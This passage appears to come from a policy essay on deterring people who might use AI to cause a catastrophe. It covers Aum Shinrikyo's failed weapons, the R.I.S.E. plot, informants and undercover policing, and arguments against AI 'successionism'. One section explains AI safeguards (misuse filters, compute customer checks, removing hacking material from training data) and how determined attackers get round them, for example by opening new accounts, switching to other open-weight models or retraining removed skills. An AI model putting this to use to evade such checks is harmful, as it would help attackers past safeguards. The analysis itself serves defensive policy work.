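A government has nothing it can threaten to take from an omnicidal actor, but he may still decide against a project that looks bound to fail. Deterrence by denial tries to make him expect failure. Denial "depends on causing hopelessness", according to a RAND study quoted by Trager and Zagorcheva.

### Three things a barrier can do

The speed camera's steel pole can stop a villager who spends all night trying to saw through it, and it can deter one who sees it and decides not to try. Another villager may respond by going to the next village, where the camera stands on a wooden post, or by saving up for a better saw.

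The council sees an undamaged camera each morning, so it may believe it has deterred all three, but it has deterred only the one who gave up.

In 1998 al-Qaida bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, partly because they were easier targets than better-protected American sites in the Middle East. Some analysts concluded that defences are futile. Trager and Zagorcheva draw nearly the opposite conclusion, because without defences terrorists could easily hit the targets they most wanted, so they would gain more from attacking and would probably attack more. According to an article on E-IR, an international relations website, the terrorism scholar Boaz Ganor thinks that defending particular targets works in the short term but that groups eventually choose others.

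An omnicidal developer would not settle for a smaller target, but he might well switch methods. In the earlier model, he went ahead only if he thought his chance of success was above about 4.8 per cent. Suppose that stealing a company's model weights would give him a 6 per cent chance, and adapting a published model a 4 per cent chance. Security that cut the first figure to 1 per cent would deter him, because both chances would then be below the threshold. But if adapting the published model gave him a 5.5 per cent chance, the same security would only make him switch to that method.

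### Waiting for a better chance

Postponement is harder to recognise than a change of target. In temporary deterrence, a group uses a lull to prepare a larger attack. Trager and Zagorcheva expect this mainly from groups whose aims leave no room for a bargain. Such a group will not give up, but it has a reason to wait if a small attack now would bring retaliation before it was ready for a large one. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that temporary deterrence may explain why terrorists attacked less often in the 1990s but killed more people per attack.

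A few quiet years are weak evidence that a barrier has changed anyone's mind. The National Institute for Public Policy's *Deterrence and Coercion of Non-State Actors* (2008) examined ten conflicts between states and armed groups, from the Barbary pirates to the Chechen wars. It counted a group as deterred if the group could still attack but refrained. In some of these cases, the attacks resumed when circumstances changed or the state's measures stopped working. In *Managing Non State Threats with Cumulative Deterrence by Denial*, Kirchofer credits Israel with considerable success in deterring Fatah and then Hamas by denial, but warns that the threat is likely to return if whatever drives people to terrorism remains.

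Trager and Zagorcheva think terrorist groups are unlikely to wait very long, because building up strength risks discovery. That risk may be lower with AI. A terrorist group has to recruit, buy equipment and rehearse, and any of these can expose it. Someone waiting for a better open-weight model can keep an ordinary job while AI companies develop the model.

### Aum's failed weapons

Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of reasons to lose hope. In 1990 its members drove trucks around the Tokyo area, releasing what they thought was a deadly bacterial poison near two American naval bases, Narita airport, the parliament and the Imperial Palace. Bleek reports that nobody seems to have fallen ill and that the authorities didn't notice. Aum shelved the work for fear of a police search, resumed it in 1992 and tried to spread anthrax in 1993. It later tried the first poison again, against individuals and a subway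 station. None of these attacks is known to have harmed anyone.

Aum kept producing its poison and supposed anthrax by the tonne, even though its members could see that the weapons didn't work. Mice given the poison showed no ill effects, and a man who fell into a tank of it nearly drowned but did not become sick. Several members accidentally breathed in the supposed anthrax and stayed healthy.

Aum was also developing chemical weapons, which eventually replaced its biological ones. The chemical weapons failed at first too. Zanders (1999), in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, describes an attempt in March 1994 to kill the leader of a rival religious group with sarin. The equipment malfunctioned and contaminated the attackers. Three months later, Aum used an improved version in Matsumoto and killed people. The difficulty of biological weapons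 had led Aum to switch methods but had not weakened its resolve.

Lack of money does not explain Aum's biological failures. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan, and the head of its biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) concludes that such weapons are much harder to make and spread than many people had claimed. It also suggests that cults may be particularly bad at this work, because a paranoid, sometimes violent atmosphere full of fantasies does not encourage sound scientific judgement. Aum's other projects support this suggestion. Members looked into giant mirrors in space, and several visited an archive in Serbia to read about machines for causing earthquakes.

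Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the study based on interviews with Aum's members, puts more weight on practical skill. According to Global Security Newswire, he said at the study's launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", while a trained chemist can follow a recipe. If he is right, a calmer group might also have failed at biology, though it would perhaps have noticed the failure sooner.

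Rosenau and Danzig explain why Aum failed, but not why failure didn't deter it. Part of the reason may be Bleek's point that getting away with its early crimes emboldened the group. The atmosphere Rosenau describes could also have contributed. People who can't judge evidence will tend to make bad weapons, and will also be slow to see that the weapons are bad. If so, barriers are least likely to discourage the groups with the least chance of success. More competent groups would be quicker to recognise a hopeless project, which is reassuring because they are also more dangerous.

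A religious group in Oregon gave up more easily. In September 1984, followers of Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh made 751 people ill by contaminating food in local restaurants, hoping to keep voters at home and win control of the county. Zanders notes that the group made no further attacks and that in October it abandoned its attempt to take over the county, having realised that the plot would not change the election result. The poisoning had worked, but the group could tell that its plan had failed because its goal had a fixed date, whereas Asahara could keep postponing his predicted end of the world.

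### Why persistence pays

Danzig compared groups like Aum to people playing Russian roulette. In Fox News' *Study terror cults persistence key to WMD attack*, he says they can keep firing blanks "and then one of the chambers turns out to be loaded".

If each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success, the chance that 20 attempts all fail is 0.98^20, or about 67 per cent. So a group that tries 20 times has about a 33 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and a group that never stops trying will almost certainly succeed eventually.

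Now suppose that each failure also has a 30 per cent chance of ending the group, because somebody notices and calls the police. The chance that the group fails and survives to try again is 0.98 × 0.7, or 0.686. Its total chance of success is

0.02 × (1 + 0.686 + 0.686² + …) = 0.02 / (1 − 0.686)

which is about 6.4 per cent, however long it keeps trying.

The table gives the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts. It adds a group that faces a stronger barrier and a group that learns from its mistakes.

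| Chance of success at each attempt | If nobody notices the failures | If each failure has a 30% chance of ending the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 33% | 6% |
| 1% | 18% | 3% |
| 2% at first, rising by one percentage point after each failure | 92% | 12% |

Making each attempt twice as hard helps less than having a 30% chance of catching the group after each failure. Detection matters even more against a group that learns, as Aum did between March and June 1994, because it prevents the later attempts, which are the most likely to succeed.

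The example also suggests that persistence can be reasonable. Suppose the group initially thinks its method is equally likely to be useless or to work 2 per cent of the time. After 20 failures, it should still think there is a 40 per cent chance that the method can work, because a method that works so rarely would usually fail 20 times in a row. A barrier that people occasionally get through may therefore never produce the hopelessness that denial depends on.

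Detection can discourage people when repeated failure does not. For the developer in the earlier model, an attempt with a 2 per cent chance of success is worth 20 and uses money and effort worth 5, so he would keep trying if nobody could catch him. If prison still counts as a loss of 50, he would do better not to start if the chance of arrest after a failure were above about 31 per cent. Barriers therefore need to be combined with detection, both to end the series of attempts and to make the first one less attractive.

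This assumes that a failure leaves something to detect. Aum's releases in 1990 left no victims and no obvious trace, so the police did not know about them.

### Barriers around AI

In late 2026, four kinds of barrier might hinder someone who wanted to use AI to cause a catastrophe. Companies protect their model weights from theft, sellers of computing power can check their customers, filters block dangerous requests, and developers can remove dangerous material from a model's training data. They differ in whether anyone would notice a failed attempt.

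Protecting weights has the advantage here. A thief has to enter someone else's network or building, where security staff may spot him even if he gets nothing. But if he succeeds, the company can't get the weights back, and he can make as many copies as he likes.

Checks on buyers of computing power are easier to get around if sellers don't share information, because a customer turned away by one company can go to another. Even checks backed by a powerful government may let some buyers through. In July 2026 the White House accused Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, of using banned Nvidia chips (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). A small group with worse aims would find it harder than a large business like Moonshot to buy thousands of chips. But it could run a finished model on just a few, and an order that small would give a seller little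 reason for suspicion.

Misuse filters can produce a record of failed attempts. If someone asks a company's model for help with an attack, the company can refuse, review their other requests and close their account. But in the calculation, detection ended the group, and closing an account does that only if the person can't open another under a false name. Filters therefore work better alongside identity checks.

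Filters may also have kept dangerous skills from spreading between models. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training its Kimi K3 model on the best outputs of Anthropic's Claude Fable. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain why K3 was good at most things but weak at hacking. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so the outputs would have contained few examples. British and American government testers tested K3 on 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in part of the Chrome browser. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that K3 never got the browser to run code of its choosing, while the strongest comparison models did so in 20 of the tasks on average. The American standards agency, NIST, cautions that its estimate of K3's overall hacking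 ability is less certain than those for other models because it rests on this one set of tasks.

K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting these attacks. If Anthropic's filters held Moonshot back at all, they did so only briefly.

In October 2026 Moonshot announced a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, and said that it had removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. Constantin reports that in Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws, K3 solved 33.3 per cent of the tasks, a version of the new model trained on the unfiltered data solved 90.5 per cent, and the release version solved 81 per cent. Removing the material had therefore eliminated only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Moonshot promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release the full weights by 4 November, and has since published them.

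Moonshot said it only wanted to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models could do. By its own count, a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, already scored 85.7 per cent. Kimi K3.1 Pro would have scored higher without the cuts, so the cuts achieved Moonshot's aim.

The cuts did very little to stop a determined attacker. If the chances of success on each software flaw were independent, an attacker who used the released model on two flaws would succeed with at least one 96 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent without the cuts. He could also download DeepSeek's model, or try to train the missing skills back into the released one. Nobody would notice his failures, because they would happen on his own computer.

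Hacking skill is a long way from the ability to kill everyone, although it might help someone steal better weights or more computing power. The Kimi figures don't rule out a cut that leaves a model with no useful skill at a dangerous task, which would be a much stronger barrier than one that leaves most of the skill. But they give little reason to rely on such cuts as the only safeguard.

### Telling people about the barrier

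A barrier can discourage only people who know about it. If the council painted its steel pole to look like wood, villagers would still try to saw through it. But publishing the pole's exact thickness would help them choose a better saw.

The effect of publicizing barriers to success depends on what developers already believe. A developer who thinks he has a 10 per cent chance of success when it is really 1 per cent might drop his plan if he learned the truth. But if he is holding back because he thinks his chance is 1 per cent when it is really 10 per cent, an honest account of the barriers could prompt him to act. Governments and companies therefore have good reason to publicize strong barriers, and to fix weak ones before describing them in detail.

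People like Asahara may not draw the intended conclusion from either kind of announcement. According to Bleek, Asahara decided after his biological weapons repeatedly failed that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. Bleek doubts that they were. If American officials had instead said that such weapons were very hard to make, Asahara might have suspected a trick in that too.

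Maier (2026) notes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was unusually frank about measuring and reducing its model's hacking ability. An attacker who read Moonshot's figures would learn that the model was still good at hacking and that DeepSeek's was slightly better. But he could also learn this by downloading and testing both models, so withholding the figures would hide little from him, and they are useful to people who defend software.

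A company that keeps its weights private has more reason to keep secret which requests get past its filters. It can announce that it looks for dangerous requests and reports the people who make them, without revealing those details. It could give them to government testers, who can check whether the filters work as well as the company says.

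## Informants and infiltration in closed groups

Filters, guards and customer checks can catch a plotter only if he encounters them. If he works on his own machines with people he trusts, outsiders may see nothing, and any warning will probably have to come from somebody who knows him. A member of his group may go to the police unprompted, or an agency may persuade one to inform. An undercover officer may join the group, and relatives and former members may describe what they have seen.

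### What each kind of source can know

Groups that plan violence usually keep the plan to an inner circle. Most of Aum Shinrikyo's members knew nothing about its weapons.

A member who volunteers information can describe what the plotters said and did before the police were involved, which is valuable in court. But the police can't choose who comes forward, and the informant may know only rumours or be lying to settle a quarrel. The police must also follow up what he says, which they largely failed to do after a follower's tip about the Sakamoto murders.

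An agency that recruits a member can pick someone close to the leaders and tell him what to find out. During the Northern Ireland conflict, the British army ran an agent known as Stakeknife inside the IRA unit that hunted informants. This gave him excellent access, but he kept his position by taking part in the unit's work, which included murder. Operation Kenova, the police investigation into the case, concluded in 2024 that running him had probably resulted in more lives lost than saved. It also found that the security forces had allowed some killings they could have prevented.

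An undercover officer has no old loyalties to the group and knows what counts as evidence, but starts as an outsider. The Undercover Policing Inquiry's *Tranche 1 Interim Report* (2023) describes how managers of a London police squad encouraged officers to become branch treasurers or membership secretaries, because these posts gave them better information without letting them set the group's direction. This can work in a political party with branches, but a group of eight friends who have known each other since school has no such posts to fill.

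Relatives notice missing money, broken contact and ill-treatment, but seldom know the group's plans. Former members may know more, though their knowledge goes out of date and officials can easily dismiss them as bitter. In June 1978 Deborah Layton, who had fled the Peoples Temple settlement in Guyana, swore in an affidavit that its members were rehearsing mass suicide. American officials did little, and five months later more than 900 people died there.

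### Two recruits in Chicago

R.I.S.E., a group that wanted to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth, lasted about two months. Its members included Allen Schwandner, 19, and Steven Pera, 18, who were college students in Chicago. A case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013) dates the group to mid-November 1971. Schwandner had written a six-page manifesto in which he argued that only a few people who would live in harmony with nature should survive. He planned to recruit eight couples.

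Carus (1998), in *Bioterrorism and Biocrimes*, gives the fullest account of how the plan ended. Pera had volunteered at a hospital laboratory, where staff found him growing bacteria unrelated to their research. They destroyed the cultures and threw him out, but he still had access to a laboratory at his college. He and Schwandner planned to contaminate Chicago's water supply, and they gave their recruits injections that were supposed to protect them. By January 1972 the group had seven or eight members. On 16 January, two of the new recruits, who had received two injections and were due a third, went to the police. The police heavily guarded the city's two main water plants and arrested the leaders two days later.

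The police believed the pair were within days of acting. Chicago's water commissioner, quoted in the Press' *Poison plot alleged* (1972), said there had been "no overt act" and no known danger to the supply. Carus reports that later tests apparently confirmed the two had typhoid bacteria, but even a successful attack on one city's water would have left nearly all of humanity alive.

The informants' knowledge had gaps. One remembered that the R, S and E in the group's name stood for Reconstruction, Society and Extermination, but had forgotten the I.

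Schwandner and Pera jumped bail and fled to Cuba. Pera came back in late 1974 and received five years' probation. Hijackers expelled from Cuba said Schwandner had been beaten to death in a prison there, according to *Chicagoan Killed in Cuba Jail?* (Petaque and Braden, 1978).

### Why recruits might talk

Carus says only that the two recruits were apparently alarmed by what the leaders planned to do. They had good reason to be, since R.I.S.E. offered them a future with about fourteen other people after the death of everyone else they had ever met. Someone who joins an ordinary terrorist group, by contrast, can imagine his family living better after it wins.

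It was also easy for them to leave. They had known about the plan for two months at most, and there is no sign that the leaders had drawn them into a serious crime or made them afraid to leave.

Aum gave its members far less chance to back out. It told recruits nothing about weapons, and by the time a trusted member found out, he had usually given up his home, his savings and several years of his life. It also killed people who tried to leave or to help others leave. In January 1994 Kotaro Ochida, a pharmacist who had left Aum, sneaked back into its compound with another former member, Hideaki Yasuda, to fetch Yasuda's sick mother. Guards caught them. Asahara told Yasuda that he could go home if he killed Ochida. Yasuda strangled Ochida, and his own guilt then gave him a reason never to speak to the police.

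So a horrifying aim protects the public only if recruits learn about it while they can still walk away. A careful leader would tell them late or not at all. Hiding the aim would be easier in an AI project than in a typhoid plot, because an engineer could spend years improving a system without learning what its owner wanted it for.

### How plots come to light

Studies of ordinary terrorism suggest that most foiled plots are discovered because someone notices something. *Building on Clues* (Strom et al., 2010) used public records to trace the first clue in 86 plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009, some foiled and some carried out. More than 80 per cent of the foiled plots were discovered through observations by police or the public.

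*Do NSA's Bulk Surveillance Programs Stop Terrorists?* (Bergen, Sterman and colleagues, 2014) examined the cases of 225 people accused of jihadist terrorism in the United States after September 2001. Tips from families and communities started about 18 per cent of the investigations, and informants 16 per cent. The National Security Agency's mass collection of telephone records started at most 1.8 per cent. In 28 per cent of cases, the public record didn't show how the investigation began, so secret methods may have mattered more than these figures show.

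A more basic weakness of both studies is that they can't include plots that no one noticed. A group so closed that no relative or recruit ever talks appears in the data only if it attacks. The groups in these studies also had ordinary political goals, and two cases, R.I.S.E. and Aum, are too few to show whether groups with apocalyptic aims leak more.

Prosecution counts can be misleading because an informant may have helped create the plot he reported. In *The Informants* (2011), the journalist Trevor Aaronson examined the cases of 508 defendants in American terrorism prosecutions since 2001. Nearly half of the cases involved an informant. Sting operations, in which the authorities play along with a crime to catch the people who join in, had led to charges against 158 defendants, 49 of whom had taken part in plots led by an agent provocateur. A government that counts all of these cases as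 foiled plots will overestimate both the danger and its own success.

### The fear of being reported

Informants can also deter a plot they never hear about. A leader who thinks any recruit might talk has to recruit fewer people and tell them less, so his group may lack the skills it needs.

Suppose that each recruit has a 10 per cent chance of supplying the one skill a project lacks, and a 5 per cent chance of informing on it. With n recruits, the chance that somebody supplies the skill and nobody informs is

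(1 − 0.9^n) × 0.95^n

The leader's chance of success is highest with eleven recruits, at about 39 per cent. If each recruit had a 15 per cent chance of informing, the best number would be only five, and his chance of success would fall to 18 per cent. The leader acts on the risk he believes he faces, so police with a reputation for good informants could have this effect even on a group that contained none. In the earlier model of the developer's decision, that reputation lowers his perceived chance of success and raises his perceived chance of being caught, both of which make him less likely to act.

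AI agents that supplied the missing skill would weaken this deterrent. A company that rented them to the leader might notice what he asked them to do and report him, but no one else would see his requests if he ran the agents on his own copy of an open-weight model.

Suspicion can wreck a group. In the late 1980s the Palestinian militant Abu Nidal had hundreds of his own followers killed as suspected traitors, and his organisation never fully recovered. But many of the dead were probably not informants, and a leader who purges doubters also removes the people most likely to argue with him.

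Some officials have deliberately spread the fear of being watched among people who were breaking no law. In 1970 an FBI memorandum recommended interviewing more dissidents, partly to convince them that there was "an FBI agent behind every mailbox". If AI researchers with unpopular views came to believe they were being watched, they would be less likely to discuss those views with colleagues who might persuade them otherwise.

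### Finding a plot or making one

Entrapment occurs when the state induces someone to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. In American federal law, once a defendant shows that the government induced him, prosecutors must prove that he was already disposed to commit the crime before government agents approached him. English judges can stop a trial if the police in effect created the crime, rather than merely giving the defendant an ordinary opportunity to commit it.

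Using informants is difficult because an informant has to sound committed and may become the most extreme member of the group. The Chicago Tribune (August 1972) described the government's case that members of Vietnam Veterans Against the War had plotted an assault on the Republican National Convention. The case appeared to rest mainly on William Lemmer, an FBI informant known as one of the group's more militant members. A jury acquitted all the defendants in 1973.

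A volunteer can end up in the same position. In 2020 Dan Chappel joined a militia in Michigan, was alarmed by its members' talk of killing police officers, and told the authorities. The FBI asked him to stay, and over the following months he and other informants recorded members discussing how to kidnap the state's governor. Defence lawyers argued that the FBI had pushed the plot forward. A jury acquitted two men and could not reach a verdict on two others, whom a second jury convicted.

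*Estimating the Prevalence of Entrapment in Post-9/11 Terrorism Cases* (Norris and Grol-Prokopczyk, 2015) checked American prosecutions for twenty possible signs of entrapment, such as whether the informant had proposed the crime, and found that these signs were common in cases with an informant or undercover agent. This doesn't show that most of the defendants were legally entrapped, since some may already have been trying to get a bomb when an informant or agent offered them a fake one.

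A lonely man who agrees with an informant's plan to end the world has shown mainly that he is suggestible. Defenders of stings say that the police can't safely wait to see whether he finds a real plot, and that argument is even more persuasive when the plot is to kill everybody. The case for a sting is much stronger if he had already tried to obtain something dangerous, as Schwandner and Pera had before their recruits spoke to the police.

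### What Britain's undercover police reported

The officers who became branch treasurers belonged to the Special Demonstration Squad, which infiltrated political groups from 1968 to 2008. The Undercover Policing Inquiry recovered about 2,600 reports that the squad produced between April 1975 and May 1978. About 1,400 covered individuals' identities and lives, including their families, jobs and opinions. The other 1,200 covered groups' meetings and activities, and only 200 of these described plans for events that might affect public order.

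Sir John Mitting, the Inquiry's chair, accepted that the squad had helped the police prepare for demonstrations. Its reports also spared them from sending large numbers of officers to peaceful events. But some of its intelligence merely confirmed the obvious, as when it reported that left-wing groups would try to stop a National Front march through Lewisham in 1977. Mitting concluded that the results did not justify the methods. Long-term infiltration could have been justified to prevent or investigate serious crime or, by the standards of the time, to watch groups that really threatened the state. Only three of the groups the squad infiltrated between 1968 and 1982 met either test.

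In those years the squad did not infiltrate right-wing groups, partly because its managers feared violence. This suggests a problem with relying on undercover officers against people planning mass murder. Harmless groups are the safest to join, so a squad that needs to show results may come to favour them.

The officers also did lasting harm to people they spied on. In February 2026 Donna McLean told the Inquiry about an undercover officer who had deceived her into a relationship and lived with her from 2003 to 2005 (Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *UCPI Daily Reports*, 2026). In June 2026 the Inquiry heard that police had destroyed files on anti-war campaigners and trade unions before it began (Morning Star's *Police admit destroying files in Spycops inquiry*).

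Lawyers for the Metropolitan Police have apologised for what they called the "indefensible" infiltration of political groups. According to The Week's *A public inquiry is laying bare decades' worth of dubious tactics*, intrusion must now be proportionate to the suspected crime or harm, sexual relationships are "never acceptable", and an oversight body has existed since 2016. But when Mitting asked in 2020 whether the police were still infiltrating political groups, he got no answer.

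The Inquiry may never find out. It has cost £140 million, according to Foot's *Campaigners fear ‘spy cops’ inquiry may be shut down* (2026), and Mitting will retire after his second interim report, due in 2027. In July 2026 the Home Office opened a consultation on whether to narrow or replace the remaining work, which was to cover more recent operations and the current rules. Ministers will decide early in 2027, according to Campaign Opposing Police Surveillance's *Spycops Survivors’ Damning Report on State’s Bid to Stop Inquiry* (2026). The campaign wants the whole Inquiry completed and calls the consultation a sham.

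Oversight of informants also has problems. In July 2026 a watchdog found that MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had misled courts about a neo-Nazi informant, and the government promised tighter controls (ABC News' *UK intelligence watchdog raps MI5 for lying to courts about a neo-Nazi informer* (2026)).

A group that discovers a spy, or merely feels surrounded, may also become more dangerous. Layton's warning about the Peoples Temple was right, but acting on it was still dangerous. Its leader, Jim Jones, had long told his followers that the government and former members were conspiring against them. When Congressman Leo Ryan came to investigate in November 1978 with worried relatives and reporters, some residents asked to leave with him. Gunmen from the settlement killed Ryan and four others, and the mass deaths followed that evening.

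### A group that has only expressed opinions

A hypothetical group of a dozen engineers meets every week and publishes essays arguing that AI should replace humanity. One essay says that human extinction would be a minor loss. Nobody has seen the engineers do anything illegal.

Under Mitting's test, the police could not justify infiltrating them, because there is no serious crime to prevent or investigate. The US Attorney General's 2008 guidelines for the FBI set similar limits. They forbid investigations whose only purpose is to monitor constitutionally protected speech, and they require specific facts before a full investigation can begin.

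A defensible threshold would require specific, credible information that someone in the group was preparing serious violence, or a crime that could make it possible, such as stealing the weights of a dangerous model. Police should also have to persuade an independent judge that less intrusive methods would not be enough. The permission should name the suspects and expire unless the judge renews it.

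Police are much more likely to infiltrate the right group if they wait for specific evidence, even though the possible death of everyone might seem to justify acting on a tiny suspicion. Suppose a thousand groups welcome an AI catastrophe or human replacement, and one of them is planning a catastrophe. An officer placed in a group at random has a 0.1 per cent chance of being in the right one. Suppose police then receive a report that a member of one group has tried to steal model weights, and that such reports are fifty times as likely to come from the dangerous group as from any given harmless one. An officer placed in that group has a nearly 5 per cent chance of being in the right one.

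A 5 per cent chance that a group is dangerous is enough to justify a closer look because so much is at stake, though it is far too low for a conviction. When the only evidence is the group's opinions, the chance is 0.1 per cent. Infiltrating all thousand groups would catch the dangerous one only if its inner circle let the officer in. It would also make members of the other 999 distrust the police, when they might otherwise have reported a dangerous colleague.

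Below the threshold, police can still read what the group publishes, and laboratories can make sure a worried member knows who to call. They can also promise not to treat him as a suspect for having shared the group's opinions.

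## Undermining the belief that catastrophe is justified

Delegitimization means trying to persuade people that it would be wrong to kill for their group's goals, even if they still share those goals. An engineer who believes this is more likely to report a plot by a group he otherwise agrees with.

### Taking away permission

Few people can help kill strangers without telling themselves it is right. Asahara gave his followers a justification by teaching them that murder could save the victim from hell. A group that loses such a justification will find it harder to recruit members and keep helpers, and some of those who remain may lose their nerve.

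The Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, the American military academy, describes radicalisation as a process that narrows a person's choices until only one seems open. It recommends discrediting the people who spread a violent message, the message itself and the values behind it, and warns that no single approach is enough. Tsutsumi Sakamoto was working to discredit Asahara himself when he looked into the supposed test of Asahara's blood. Aum killed Sakamoto quickly, which suggests that its leaders knew how much they depended on being believed.

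The earlier model of the developer's decision shows how delegitimization differs from punishment and from ordinary debate. A heavier sentence raises L, the loss he suffers if the police catch him. A debate about whether extinction would be good might lower V, the value he places on it. Delegitimization adds a new cost, G, for the guilt he expects to feel about making the attempt at all:

p* = (qL + K + G) / (V + qL)

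If G is 50 and the other numbers stay the same, the chance of success he needs rises from 4.8 to about 9.6 per cent. He would feel the guilt even if he were sure nobody would catch him.

The threat of disgrace can also deter. Sin describes "deterrence by delegitimization", in which a group's leaders hold back because violence would lose them the approval of the people around them. He credits the idea to a 2011 article by Wilner. Al-Qaida leader Ayman al-Zawahiri had this worry in 2005, when he wrote to Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the head of its Iraqi branch, warning that filmed beheadings were alienating ordinary Muslims. That November Zarqawi's men bombed three hotels in Jordan, and the share of Jordanians who told the Pew Research Center they had confidence in bin Laden fell from about 60 per cent in 2005 to 24 per cent in 2006. But Zarqawi had ignored the warning, and his group kept bombing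 after its support collapsed.

### The Libyans who changed their minds

The Chechens who seized the Moscow theatre boasted of wanting to die. Wilner points out that this echoed a message an Arab commander sent to the Persians in 634, before a battle in which his army was outnumbered. Many Western listeners took the boast for madness, but the hostage-takers were claiming to be part of a sacred history, and someone who knows that history better can dispute the claim.

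Long and Wilner (2014), in *Delegitimizing al-Qaida*, apply this idea to al-Qaida's "metanarrative", the overarching story it uses to recruit militants and supporters. They argue that the United States and its allies can make recruiting harder by delegitimizing the ideological motives behind that story. Kamolnick (2012), in *Delegitimizing Al-Qaeda*, argues on the movement's own terms that Islamic law forbids its terrorism.

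Jihadists were more likely to listen to the leaders of the Libyan Islamic Fighting Group about Islamic law than to an American official. The leaders had fought in Afghanistan and spent the 1990s trying to overthrow Muammar Gaddafi, and in 2007 al-Qaida announced that the group had joined it. In September 2009 six of them, including the group's commander, Abdelhakim Belhadj, and its chief religious authority, Sami al-Saadi, renounced their war from prison in Tripoli. In a book of more than 400 pages known as the *Corrective Studies*, they argued that Islamic law forbade Muslims to take up arms against their rulers, and that even in a lawful jihad fighters must spare women, children and other non-combatants.

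Nobody could accuse these men of cowardice or of ignorance of the texts, and one was the brother of a senior al-Qaida commander, Abu Yahya al-Libi. But they were prisoners who had been negotiating with Gaddafi's son, and the government released Belhadj, al-Saadi and about 200 other prisoners six months later. Zawahiri had already mocked an Egyptian militant who recanted in prison, asking whether the cells now had fax machines and whether these shared a line with the electric-shock equipment. But he then wrote a reply of nearly 200 pages, so he evidently thought some of his followers might listen to the militant.

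The effects of the Libyan book are hard to establish. In 2011 Belhadj and many of his former comrades took up arms against Gaddafi after all, but they did so as part of a popular uprising, and Belhadj went on to lead a party in the 2012 election. Their rejection of al-Qaida seems to have lasted longer than their rejection of rebellion. Abu Yahya stayed with al-Qaida until an American drone killed him in 2012. No one has a good count of the people who decided against joining al-Qaida because of the book, and CTC Sentinel (2025) reports that al-Qaida is trying to rebuild and still intends to attack the West.

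Belhadj's party also illustrates a point from Chowdhury and Krebs (2010) in *Talking about terror*. They argue that a state can defeat a terrorist insurgency in the long run only if it undermines the legitimacy of violence and makes room for a less violent politics that the group's community accepts as legitimate. AI successionists already have such a politics, since they are free to publish and argue. This makes it easier to condemn violence without asking them to give up their cause.

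### Do failed predictions break belief?

Critics would have less to do if extremists lost faith whenever their predictions failed, but for decades many psychologists thought that such failures strengthened believers' faith. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter, describes a small group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago housewife who believed that aliens sent her messages. She predicted that a flood would devastate North America on 21 December 1954 and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. According to the book, when neither came, the committed members believed more firmly and began eagerly seeking converts. Festinger used the case to support his theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people try to reduce the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs.

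*Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) checked this account against Festinger's newly unsealed papers and concluded that its central claims were false. The group had sought converts well before the flood was due. It sent letters to editors, planned a book and pressed five visiting teenagers to accept that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. After the flood failed to come, the group dissolved. Martin told a flying saucer magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected the aliens to pick her up physically, and she never defended the prediction in the 24 volumes of her later teachings.

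The researchers had also influenced the events they claimed to observe. Martin's followers revered one of them, Riecken, as "Brother Henry". On the night the predicted flood failed to come, he mocked Martin's first explanation and walked out, then came back and announced that his doubts had gone. She wrote only afterwards that the group's goodness had persuaded God to call off the flood, and this message became the book's best-known example of belief surviving disproof.

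Kelly has stronger evidence about Martin than about her chief followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead. Martin's own words show that she backed away from the prediction, but for the Laugheads he relies mostly on their later silence. All three stopped believing in the predicted date and rescue, but they still believed in aliens and psychic messages, which had made the prediction seem plausible to them.

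Kelly also argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because a group that has fallen apart is hard to study. An influential 1985 review cited five survivors, but he found that two had broken up at once, one had lost many members and the fate of another was impossible to verify. The Jehovah's Witnesses survived several failed predictions, but studies found that they recruited less successfully afterwards.

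So a failed prediction often damages a group, but it may not make the group less dangerous. Asahara took his election defeat as a sign that he should obtain weapons. Arguments for human replacement are also harder to disprove than Martin's prediction of a flood, because they seldom include a date. The claim that machines will make better use of the world than people could be decisively tested only after the people had gone. A capable AI system that behaved cruelly might embarrass anyone who had said that intelligence leads to kindness, but they could always say that the next system would be better.

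### Why replacement appeals to people who build AI

Some critics of successionism explain its spread through memetics, the study of how ideas pass from person to person. They start from the discomfort of people who work on AI, know that it might kill everyone, and want to think well of themselves. These people may also be sad that machines could make them obsolete, anxious to end up on the winning side, and used to thinking of new technology as progress. In their view, the belief that AI is humanity's rightful heir relieves all of these tensions at once, because it lets engineers see their reckless work as heroic.

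On this account, people assemble the belief that catastrophe is justified from familiar complaints about human cruelty, sympathy for machines that might have feelings, and the notion that history moves in one direction. Chatbots may help spread a milder version, because users spend more time with a chatbot that claims to be conscious and do more to protect it.

Some people may welcome human replacement because the belief relieves their dread, but that doesn't show that they are wrong, and other successionists may never have felt such dread. One could give an equally unflattering explanation of why others fear an AI catastrophe, since it can be exciting to feel that you know a terrible secret. The critics answer that successionism's merits can't explain its popularity, because few philosophers endorse it and it doesn't help anyone predict anything. That answer will convince only people who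 already think the arguments for successionism are poor.

If the account is even partly right, refuting successionism won't be enough. People who give up the belief will feel the discomfort again, so they will find the belief easier to give up if they can be proud of something else, such as making AI safe.

### Replies to the case for replacement

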